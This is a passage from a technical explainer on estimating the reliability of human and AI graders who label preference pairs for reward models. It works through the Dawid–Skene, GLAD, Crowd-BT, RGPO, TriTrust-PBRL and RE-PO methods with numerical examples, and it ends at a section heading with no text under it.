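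A developer who chooses individual graders by their scores should allow for the noise in those scores. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who had each answered ten control questions. A selection rule that penalised uncertain reliability estimates picked fewer than ten workers, and their weighted vote was more accurate than that of a larger group chosen to use up the budget.

Each check question takes the place of a pair that needs a label. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out how to split a fixed number of questions per grader so that the final answers are as accurate as possible. When the checks are the only evidence about a grader, the best number is roughly the square root of the total, or about 20 checks for someone who answers 400 questions. This result was derived for numerical estimates such as prices, so it is only a rough guide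 for preference labels. Twenty checks may be enough to improve a weighted average over many graders, but tiering depends on the estimate for each grader, which has an interval of ±18 points at 80% reliability.

Check questions can also make graders look better than they are. Workers may recognise questions from a small pool, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out, and may share the answers. Developers also tend to choose pairs with an obvious winner, since gold labels are easiest to assign to those.

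Mistakes in the gold labels usually make a grader look less reliable than they are, because a match shows only that the grader agrees with another fallible grader. If the gold labels are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the grader's, a grader who is right 90% of the time will match them on only 82% of checks (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

### Reliability from agreement alone

Agreement can still reveal reliability if there are enough graders. Assume that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, that each grader is equally accurate in both cases, and that graders err independently. Two graders with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

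a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Write c = 2p − 1 for each grader's excess of right labels over wrong ones, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Substituting p = (1 + c)/2 gives

a = [(1 + c₁)(1 + c₂) + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)] / 4 = (1 + c₁c₂) / 2

and therefore

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

One agreement rate gives only the product of two unknowns. If two graders agree on 74% of pairs, the product is 0.48, which fits reliabilities of 90% and 80% but also fits 100% and 74%. A third grader provides two more equations, enough to solve for all three:

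(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. If a is the agreement rate, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For grader 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so the reliability is 0.90. The same calculation, which uses no known correct answers, gives 0.80 for grader 2 and 0.70 for grader 3.

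The square root could also be negative, because graders with reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three. Bonald and Combes (2016) proved in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that the solution is unique if at least three graders do better or worse than chance and the graders as a group are right more often than wrong.

Estimates from agreement are less precise than those from check questions. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derives confidence intervals for the three-grader formula. For this example with 1,000 pairs, the method gives the following 95% intervals.

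| True reliability | With gold labels for all 1,000 pairs | From agreement on the same pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | ±1.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 80% | ±2.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| 70% | ±2.8 points | ±3.6 points |

Without gold labels, the best grader's reliability estimate has the widest interval, because that grader, such as a specialist among crowd workers, can only be compared with worse ones. Bonald and Combes found that the number of shared pairs needed grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/c, where c measures how informative the most informative pair of other graders is. If those two graders are right 70% of the time rather than 90%, c halves and the developer needs about 16 times as many shared pairs.

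If two graders both favour whichever answer comes first, they will agree more often than they would from accuracy alone. Randomising the answer order separately for each grader makes the resulting errors independent. When graders can also choose a tie, each pair has two possible wrong labels. *Vector Prism* (2025), a paper on animating graphics, uses a version of the agreement formula for k possible labels, in which the last term becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). This version assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely, which is doubtful here because a grader is more likely to mistake a narrow win for a tie than for a clear loss. None of these formulas works on datasets with a single label per pair, where the label has to be compared with the reward model's prediction instead.

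### When graders share errors

The assumption that graders err independently matters most. In an example with the same true reliabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, graders 1 and 2 share some mistakes, so they agree on 80% of pairs instead of 74%. Grader 3 still errs independently and agrees with each of them as often as before.

| Grader | True reliability | Estimate from agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
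| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two graders who share errors look more reliable than they are, and the independent grader looks less reliable. The estimates of confidence are further off than the estimates of reliability. When graders 1 and 2 agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time, but the developer would conclude from these figures that they are wrong about 1% of the time.

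With three graders, the data can't reveal shared errors, because three reliabilities can fit almost any three agreement rates. Four graders give six agreement rates, and if the graders' errors are independent, (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) must equal (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1). If a fourth, independent grader with a reliability of 0.80 joins the three above, the two products are 0.144 and 0.115. A gap like that, on enough pairs, is evidence that some graders share errors. But if all four graders pick the longer answer with occasional slips, the products will match, and the formula will measure how reliably each grader notices length.

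Graders can tend to make errors on the same pairs without sharing any bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every grader is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and half the pairs are hard. Each grader's true reliability is then 75%. Two such graders agree on 90.5% of easy pairs and 50.5% of hard ones, or 70.5% overall. With that agreement rate, the three-grader formula gives a reliability of 82%, which is 7 percentage points too high.

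Even a developer who knows each grader's true accuracy can combine the votes badly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three graders in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each grader. The paper's alternative also models how pairs of graders vote together, so it can give less weight to redundant agreement among AI judges.

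### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The three-grader formula reduces each grader to one number and requires every two graders to have labelled enough of the same items. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a more flexible method, developed for patient records. It gives each grader a confusion table showing how often the grader chooses each label for each true answer. For example, a table might show that a grader picks A on 75% of pairs where A is better and on 40% of pairs where B is better. The algorithm estimates these tables and the true labels together.

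1. Guess the true label of each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and fill in each grader's confusion table by counting. Also count how often A is the better answer overall.
3. Use the tables and Bayes' rule to recompute the probability that A is better on each pair.
4. Recount the tables. A pair that now has a 70% chance of favouring A counts as 0.7 of a pair where A is better and 0.3 of a pair where B is better.
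5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example with reliabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and independent errors, comparing each grader with the majority gives first estimates of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The estimates for the two weaker graders are too high because each grader's own vote helps to decide the majority. The next pass gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72. With enough data, further passes of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", gradually bring the estimates to the true values.

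Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through step 3 in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, using numbers that also apply to preference labels. Suppose answer A always comes from an older model and is better on only 20% of pairs. Graders 1 and 2 vote for A, and grader 3 votes for B.

| Grader | Names A when A is better | Names A when B is better | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
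| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.00975. If B is better, it is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.0768. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, even though the majority voted for A. If A and B were initially equally likely to be better, B would still have a 66% chance. A grader who names A 90% of the time whichever answer is better has no effect on the result, because the 0.9 multiplies both products and cancels.

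The gain from estimating reliability, compared with taking a majority vote, depends on how bad the worst graders are. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the figures were 85.4% and 88.7%. Developers who already screen their graders will probably see a gain closer to the smaller one.

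The algorithm converges to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one, so it is worth running it from several starting points. If most graders are usually wrong, it will settle on reversed labels. It also assumes that graders' errors are independent, so it gives higher reliability estimates to graders who share mistakes, as the three-grader formula does.

Estimating the reliability of a grader with few labels requires a prior, which works like a set of imaginary past answers. Without one, a grader who matches the inferred label on three pairs out of three gets a reliability of 100% and an infinite voting weight. If the developer first adds eight imaginary right answers and two wrong ones, the estimate is 11/13, or 85%. For a grader with 300 labels, the same prior hardly changes the estimate.

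In this scheme, check questions are pairs whose true label the algorithm can't change. They prevent it from reversing all the labels, and ordinary pairs then add to the evidence about each grader, so the developer needs fewer checks. In the case Liu, Steyvers and Ihler analysed, the best number of checks per grader fell from the square root of the grader's workload to the workload divided by the square root of the total number of items. With 400 questions per grader and 10,000 items, that is 4 checks instead of 20. They warn that the joint method can do badly when its model of the graders is wrong.

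*VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, combined gold items with a strong prior. The prior credited in-house experts with 50 imaginary correct labels because they had no track record on the crowd's tasks. A prior that strong mostly reflects the developer's opinion. If an expert got only 20 of 30 items of one kind right, the estimate would still be 70/80, or 88%.

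### Adding the difficulty of each pair

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dealt with varying difficulty in a model called GLAD. It has one number for each grader's skill and another for how easy each item is:

P(label is right) = σ(skill × easiness)

A grader with a skill of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, and 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.5. Doubling the skill raises these figures to 98% and 73%. A grader who is worse than chance has a negative skill. GLAD's formula has the same form as the scaled-sensitivity model, with easiness in place of the score gap. However, GLAD estimates each item's easiness from the votes on that item alone, whereas a reward model can infer the score gap from similar pairs.

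In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 crowd workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD agreed with certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority voting agreed with them on 72%. The workers supplied about 22 labels per photograph, whereas preference datasets rarely have more than five per pair. With so few labels, the estimate of difficulty would depend heavily on the prior.

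### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to conflicting preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first runs the algorithm with the labels A, B and tie. It keeps the most probable label for each pair and drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie. A grader's reliability score q is the average of the three entries for correct labels in that grader's confusion table.

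The method then gives each remaining pair a training weight. Ignoring tie votes, it adds up the q scores on each side and converts them to shares that sum to one. It measures how evenly the shares are split by their entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The training loss for the pair is then multiplied by

½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

With the default λ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote and 0.50 for an even split, so contested pairs still have more than half the influence of unanimous ones. If a specialist with a score of 0.8 picks B and two crowd workers with scores of 0.6 each pick A, the shares are 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, and the weight is 0.51. The weight doesn't depend on how many people voted, so one vote for B and three ties would count as unanimous if the pair survived the first step.

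Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness labels from MultiPref, which came from 227 graders, and those for 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained two small models with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, using each method with and without RGPO. The baselines gave every grader an equal vote. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length.

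| Model and training method | MultiPref, equal votes | MultiPref, RGPO | HelpSteer2, equal votes | HelpSteer2, RGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
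| Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO did better in all twelve comparisons, with a median gain of about 2.4 points, and in ten of twelve on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard. The largest gains were mostly in cases where ordinary training went badly. The Qwen model scored 49.1% before any preference training, and all three HelpSteer2 runs lowered that score, with RGPO only making the drop smaller.

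Most of the benefit came from the relabelling. For the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, relabelling alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it only to 35.8%. The win rate also varied with λ, from 36.1% to 39.1% for values between 0.5 and 3, with no clear pattern. That spread is as large as the gain from the whole method.

It is less clear that the gain came from knowing which graders are reliable. On MultiPref, relabelling raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and ties were dropped from training. Removing contested pairs alone might have helped about as much. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding labels that graders had marked as unsure. This gave 36.1%, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer control would have dropped as many pairs as RGPO did.

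The HelpSteer2 results strengthen this doubt. That dataset doesn't identify its graders, so the researchers treated each position in a pair's list of labels as one grader. They found consistent differences between the positions, but a position may mix labels from many people. The estimated scores for individuals were also unreliable on MultiPref, where the lowest scores belonged mainly to graders who had labelled very few pairs.

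## Learning reliability and the reward model together

The reward model can serve as a common reference for comparing two graders who have never labelled the same pair. It trains on everyone's labels, so one grader's labels also affect its scores for similar answers in another grader's pairs. If a crowd worker's labels repeatedly contradict patterns that hold in the rest of the data, that is evidence that the worker is unreliable, even if nobody else labelled those pairs.

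Suppose a well-calibrated reward model gives the answer it favours an 80% chance of being preferred on each of a grader's pairs. A faithful grader would choose that answer 80% of the time, and a grader who guesses would choose it 50% of the time. One who flips 30% of labels would choose it 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Solving for the reliability gives

reliability = (match rate − 0.2) / 0.6

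so a match rate of 62% implies a reliability of 70%. The difficulty is that the developer starts with neither a good reward model nor the graders' reliabilities, and needs each to estimate the other.

### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues solved this problem for ranking a fixed set of items in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013). Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each item a score and each grader an error rate, and fits both by maximizing the probability of the observed labels under the label-flip model.

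The algorithm first fits the scores as if every grader were perfect. It then estimates the error rates with the scores held fixed, and alternates between fitting scores and estimating error rates. Each item also gets an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against a dummy item, which stops the score of an item that won every comparison from growing without limit.

In a simulation, Chen and colleagues used 4,000 labels to rank 100 items. The 100 graders were right 67% of the time on average, and about a quarter of them were wrong more often than right. The table shows the share of all item pairs that each method ranked correctly.

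| Distinct pairs | Labels per pair | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 1 | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 74.5% | 79.3% |

Crowd-BT did best when every pair had a single label. Repeated labels gave slightly better estimates of the graders' reliabilities (a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.96), but 200 pairs were too few to order 100 items well. The simulation was easier than real preference data can be, because each item appeared in about 80 of the 4,000 comparisons. An answer in a preference dataset may appear in only one, so graders can be compared only through a reward model that generalises from the text.

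The gain was much smaller on real data. When 624 crowd workers compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents, Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly and Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Most of these workers were good, which left little to correct. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also estimate scores and workers' competence together, but they use the scaled-sensitivity model instead of label flips.

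### Trust values below zero

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, replace the fixed list of scores with a neural reward model. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, is for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which graders compare short recordings of an agent's behaviour. Each grader has a number βₖ, called trust, which multiplies the score gap Δ between recordings A and B:

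P(grader k prefers A) = σ(βₖΔ)

This is the scaled-sensitivity model, except that trust can be negative. Each training step moves a grader's trust in proportion to the sum, over that grader's labels, of

[y − σ(βₖΔ)] · Δ

where y is 1 if the grader chose A and 0 if the grader chose B.

When A scores two points higher than B and a grader's trust β is zero, each choice of A pushes β up by 1 and each choice of B pushes it down by 1. If the grader picks A 70% of the time, the average push is +0.4, and β rises until the predicted rate σ(2β) is also 70%, at β = 0.42. If the grader guesses, the pushes cancel, and if β drifts up to 0.5 by chance, the average push becomes −0.46, back toward zero. If the grader picks A only 30% of the time, β ends up at −0.42, and the reward model then trains on the reverse of that grader's labels, which filtering would have discarded.

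The simple version is unstable because its predictions depend only on the product of trust and score gap. Doubling every trust value and halving every gap leaves them unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore pass each trust value through the tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1, and divide the results by the largest absolute value among them. When they update the reward model, they also weight each grader's labels by the size of that grader's trust. For the same prediction error, a grader with an eighth of the top trust then has one sixty-fourth of the most trusted grader's influence. Scores and trust change in the same step, but each update treats the other quantity as fixed.

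With two reliable graders, two who guessed and one who reversed the true preference, a simulated walking robot earned about 950 points under the full method and about 550 without the extra weighting. When label flips replaced trust, the score levelled off around 850 and later dropped to about 700.

### Why the labels can't settle the sign

If every score gap Δ and every trust value βₖ changes sign, each product βₖΔ stays the same. Three reliable graders and one who reverses everything will therefore produce the same labels as three who reverse everything and one reliable grader, with the sign of every score flipped. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, with each error rate e becoming 1 − e. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because both explanations fit them equally well. An agent trained on the wrong one would learn to do what the graders liked least.

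The likelihood can't break the tie, so Hosseini and colleagues rely on a reliable majority and a careful starting point. They start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every grader, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which the majority determines the direction. Trust then rises for graders who match that direction and falls for the rest. If the scores start out large and random, they already have a direction before any label has had an effect, and the same feedback can lock it in. The table shows how often 200 simulated runs ended with scores that had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones.

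| Graders | Large random starting scores | Starting scores of zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of ten graders. Starting from zero, the method found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs when reliable graders outnumbered reversed ones, did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and failed when there were more reversed graders. Reliable graders don't have to be a majority of the whole group, because graders who guess have little effect. Two reliable graders out of five can be enough if one of the others is reversed and two guess.

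A few gold labels can replace the assumption about the majority. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, graders were right only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ranked 10.9% of pairs correctly when it started by assuming every grader was reliable, almost completely reversing the true order. It ranked 89.7% correctly when it started from each grader's score on five gold pairs. Determining only whether the reward model's whole ranking is reversed takes even less work. If the correctly oriented model would get 90% of gold pairs right, the majority result on five gold pairs will identify the correct orientation 99% of the time.

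A reversal of the whole reward model is unlikely for language models, since most graders do better than chance and training starts from a model that already writes reasonable answers. Errors of sign or scale within a single subject are more worrying. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine scores and trust values, apart from a constant, a common scale and a common sign, if comparisons connect all the items and shared pairs connect all the graders. Neither their experiments nor most preference datasets meet the second condition. If only pharmacists label dose questions, a trust of 1 with a score gap of 2 predicts the same labels as a trust of 0.5 with a gap of 4, or a trust of −1 with a gap of −2. The only evidence against the wrong combinations is how the reward model generalises from other subjects.

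### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, with graders who labelled separate sets of pairs. On three of the tasks, they compared it with PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally; RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong; and MCP, which mixes preference pairs to reduce the effect of bad labels. One grader in four reversed the true preference.

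On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to push an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while RIME, the best baseline, scored at most 570. On Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. Its advantage shrank when the fourth grader guessed instead, because a guesser's labels contain no information to recover.

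Experiments on the fourth task, Walker-Walk, varied the mixture of five graders and the number of labels. With 500 comparisons, two reliable graders and three guessers gave an average score of 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed grader raised it to 533. With the same number of comparisons, this kind of swap helped in three of four matched pairs of mixtures, though each score is an average of only five runs.

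These experiments favour the method because the simulated graders follow the error model it assumes, and because RIME and MCP were not built for graders who are consistently wrong. A human grader like that would probably have misread the instructions or confused two buttons. Graders who are wrong about some answers and right about others are surely more common. In the closest test of this, one grader reversed the true preference at random, a quarter or half of the time. The trust assigned to that grader settled near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignored the grader's labels.

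### RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the label-flip model with DPO and similar training methods for language models. Like Dawid–Skene, it alternates between two steps, but it uses the language model's own predictions in place of other graders' votes.

The expectation step computes the probability that each label is correct. If P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and e is the grader's current error rate, then

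confidence = (1 − e)P / [(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]

On the kidney question, the model gives the correct answer, B, a 73% chance. The crowd worker, who is right 70% of the time, chose A, so the confidence in that label is 0.7 × 0.27 / (0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.73), or 46%. The pharmacist, who is right 90% of the time, chose B, so the confidence in that label is 96%.

The maximisation step updates the language model and the graders' reliabilities. The model trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite, weighted by the confidence in the recorded label. A grader's new reliability is the average confidence in that grader's labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues work in small batches and move each reliability a tenth of the way toward the grader's average confidence in the batch. An average of 0.60 would lower a reliability of 0.70 to 0.69.

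With DPO, the pull of a label on the score gap is its confidence minus P. This is 0.19 for the crowd worker and 0.23 for the pharmacist, the same as when the developer knows the error rates and puts them in the likelihood. If a grader is right more than half the time, confidence is always higher than P, so even a label with confidence near zero pulls weakly toward the recorded answer. Cao and colleagues describe training as changing direction when confidence approaches zero, but with DPO the direction changes only for a grader whose reliability falls below one half.

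The labels with the lowest confidence under RE-PO illustrate the kind of error it catches. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. The recorded winner gave the right number, then invented and answered a series of unrelated problems. The loser gave the same number and one line of explanation. RE-PO's confidence in that label was 3.7%.

The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length.

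| Model and training data | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback prompts | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MultiPref | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, RE-PO also improved three other training methods on both models, and the median gain over all eight comparisons was just under three points. The seven-point gain in the first row depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues started every reliability at 0.9, and starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 cut the gain to between two and three points. How quickly the reliabilities changed mattered about as much.

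It is unclear how much of this comes from knowing which grader gave each label. The UltraFeedback datasets don't identify their graders, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one grader. MultiPref does identify them, and RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 graders. The gain for Llama was 4.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the two-stage method of Huang and colleagues on the same dataset, though the training set-ups differ. But the experiment did not include a version with one reliability shared by all graders, so it does not show whether the individual estimates helped.

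Most of the 227 reliability estimates were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones that persisted whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99. RE-PO treats the underlying preference as uncertain, so a grader can be reliable without nearly always matching a common reference. If 60% of people would prefer one answer, two perfectly faithful graders will agree on 52% of such pairs, and neither will lose any reliability. Two MultiPref experts gave the same label on only half of pairs, which would be impossible if each nearly always matched a common reference. The estimates therefore aren't directly comparable with scores on check questions.

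Cao and colleagues checked the estimates by adding known amounts of random noise to copies of a dataset and training a small model, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, including when one simulated grader got steadily worse while another stayed the same. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the language model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a condition no real model meets.

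### One weight for each comparison

A developer who doesn't know which grader gave each label can still look for individual labels that seem wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported that a crude version of this, flipping the 20% of labels that an ensemble of reward models supported least, improved a reward model.

Luo and colleagues give every comparison its own reliability w between 0 and 1, and model the chance of the recorded label as wP + (1 − w)(1 − P). This statistical model is useless on its own because it has at least one unknown for every label, so a reward model could contradict any label and still fit it by setting w to zero. The method works only because they assume that most labels are right and penalize low values of w. The penalty is zero when w = 1 and grows as w falls, but it levels off, so overwhelming evidence can still reverse a label.

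Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then divides each label's score gap by a robust estimate of the gaps' standard deviation. In the language-model experiment, a label kept its full weight unless the model contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations. A label that the model contradicted by two standard deviations got a weight of 0.66 on the first pass, which treats it like the label of a grader who is right 66% of the time. Training continues with the new weights, which the method recomputes as the model changes. The initial DPO fit also settles the sign, because it takes the labels at face value.

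Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flipped label among n comparisons, with one label each, requires score gaps of at least roughly ln n. For 20,000 comparisons, that means a gap of about ten points, or a true preference of 99.995%, and few real pairs are that clear. In simulations where flips affected only clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. In the language-model experiment, it flagged about 30% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other labels, and at most half of its flags were right.

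Yet in this experiment, flipped labels did not reduce the performance of Luo and colleagues' method. Cho and colleagues' method did equally well without identifying the flips. When 30% of labels were wrong, 30% of its total correction fell on them, as would happen by chance, compared with 51% for Luo and colleagues' method. So these methods probably succeed more by softening the loss on labels that disagree with the model's predictions than by identifying mistakes.

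A developer who knows who gave each label should use that information, because 300 labels from the same person can show clearly that the person is guessing, while a single contradicted label is only weak evidence of it.

### Expertise that varies by subject

Giving each grader a single trust value means assuming that they are equally good at every subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman pointed out in *The Expertise Problem* (2022) that a label's reliability depends both on the grader and on how well the grader knows the relevant part of the task.

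The crowd worker who is right 85% of the time about politeness and 55% of the time about doses has an average reliability of 70% if the labels are split equally between the two. When the answers being compared are closely matched, the information in a label is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the reliability. This gives 0.49 for politeness, 0.01 for doses and 0.16 at the average. Using the average therefore overstates the information in the dose labels by a factor of 16 and puts the information in the politeness labels at about a third of its true value.

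The natural extension is to let trust depend on the prompt x, so that the grader's choices follow σ(βₖ(x)Δ). Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied methods that take each simulated grader's expertise as given. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues (2025) learned the reward model and each grader's expertise together, in a setting where expertise could vary with the situation. They didn't allow negative expertise, which removes the ambiguity about the sign, and they used a trusted set of labels to decide which version of the trained model to keep. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) models differences in expertise and cost to choose whom to ask.

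Expertise that varies by subject is harder to estimate for two reasons. Each grader's labels are spread over more unknowns, so a crowd worker with 40 labels across five subjects averages only eight per subject. Also, if a grader's labels about doses look random, either the grader is guessing or the answers are about equally good. One grader's labels can't distinguish these cases, but check questions or labels from a second grader with a different level of expertise can. For most datasets, estimating one reliability for each tier in each subject is probably more realistic than estimating one for each person.

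### The circularity objection

All of these methods measure graders against a model that learned from the same graders. If the model is wrong about something, a grader who is right about it will look unreliable. This affects specialists most, because developers hire them for the cases that crowd workers get wrong.

Suppose crowd workers have taught the reward model to favour long answers about doses, so that it gives the long, wrong answer an 80% chance when the correct answer should get 80%. Its probabilities on other subjects are right. A faithful pharmacist will match the model on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of dose pairs. If half of the pharmacist's labels are about doses, the overall match rate is 50%. The match-rate formula then gives an estimated reliability of 50%, so the labels have no effect. If all of them are about doses, the estimated reliability is zero and the method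 reverses every label, while a crowd worker who shares the preference for length gets an estimated reliability of 100%.

This calculation holds the reward model fixed, but the pharmacist's labels would also help train it. Whether they correct the model in time depends largely on how many of the dose labels come from crowd workers. The researchers' own results show that the danger is real. Hosseini and colleagues' method failed in every run with one reliable grader and three reversed ones. Luo and colleagues note that when errors depend on a feature of the answers, the first fit can point in the wrong direction, and their method will then stay near it. In their simulations of such errors, the average angle between the estimated and true preferences was 0.59 radians with ordinary training and 0.57 with their method, compared with 0.15 with correct labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that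 a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

One reply is that the reward model, unlike a single grader, pools thousands of labels, so random errors largely cancel and the model can be more accurate than any of the people it learned from. The experiments with added noise support this reply, but pooling doesn't cancel errors that many graders share.

Caution early in training also limits the damage. When the model gives both answers a 50% chance, RE-PO's confidence in a label equals the grader's assumed reliability, so an untrained model can't lower any grader's estimated reliability. A strong prior also slows later changes to that estimate. But if the model goes on to learn the shared error, a prior only delays the problem.

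A developer can also have specialists label some ordinary pairs. In the example above, if only a fifth of the pharmacist's labels were about doses, the pharmacist's estimated reliability would be 80%, and those labels would still carry substantial weight on the disputed questions. This protection depends on using one reliability estimate for all subjects. If the developer estimates reliability separately for doses, the pharmacist's labels on other subjects no longer raise the estimate for doses, which falls to zero. Separate estimates describe graders better but make the model more vulnerable to the reward model's blind spots.

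The most convincing reply is to tie the estimates to evidence from outside the model. A developer can measure the pharmacists' reliability with check questions and hold it fixed while the algorithm estimates everyone else's. The gold labels have to cover the disputed subject, because gold pairs about ordinary chat could confirm the reward model's overall orientation without correcting its error about doses. If a method assigns low reliability to a group of specialists, the developer should buy gold labels in their subject before discounting their work.

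## Splitting a labelling budget between cheap and accurate graders

The money for those gold labels could instead buy many more cheap ones. A developer usually has to choose the split before anyone knows which cases are hard. The best split depends on the prices, the budget and whether the cheap graders' errors are random.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the cost of a preference label at $0.0011 from GPT-4o and $0.67 from a human annotation service, about 600 times as much. The trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A specialist's label costs roughly ten times as much as a crowd worker's.

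### The break-even price

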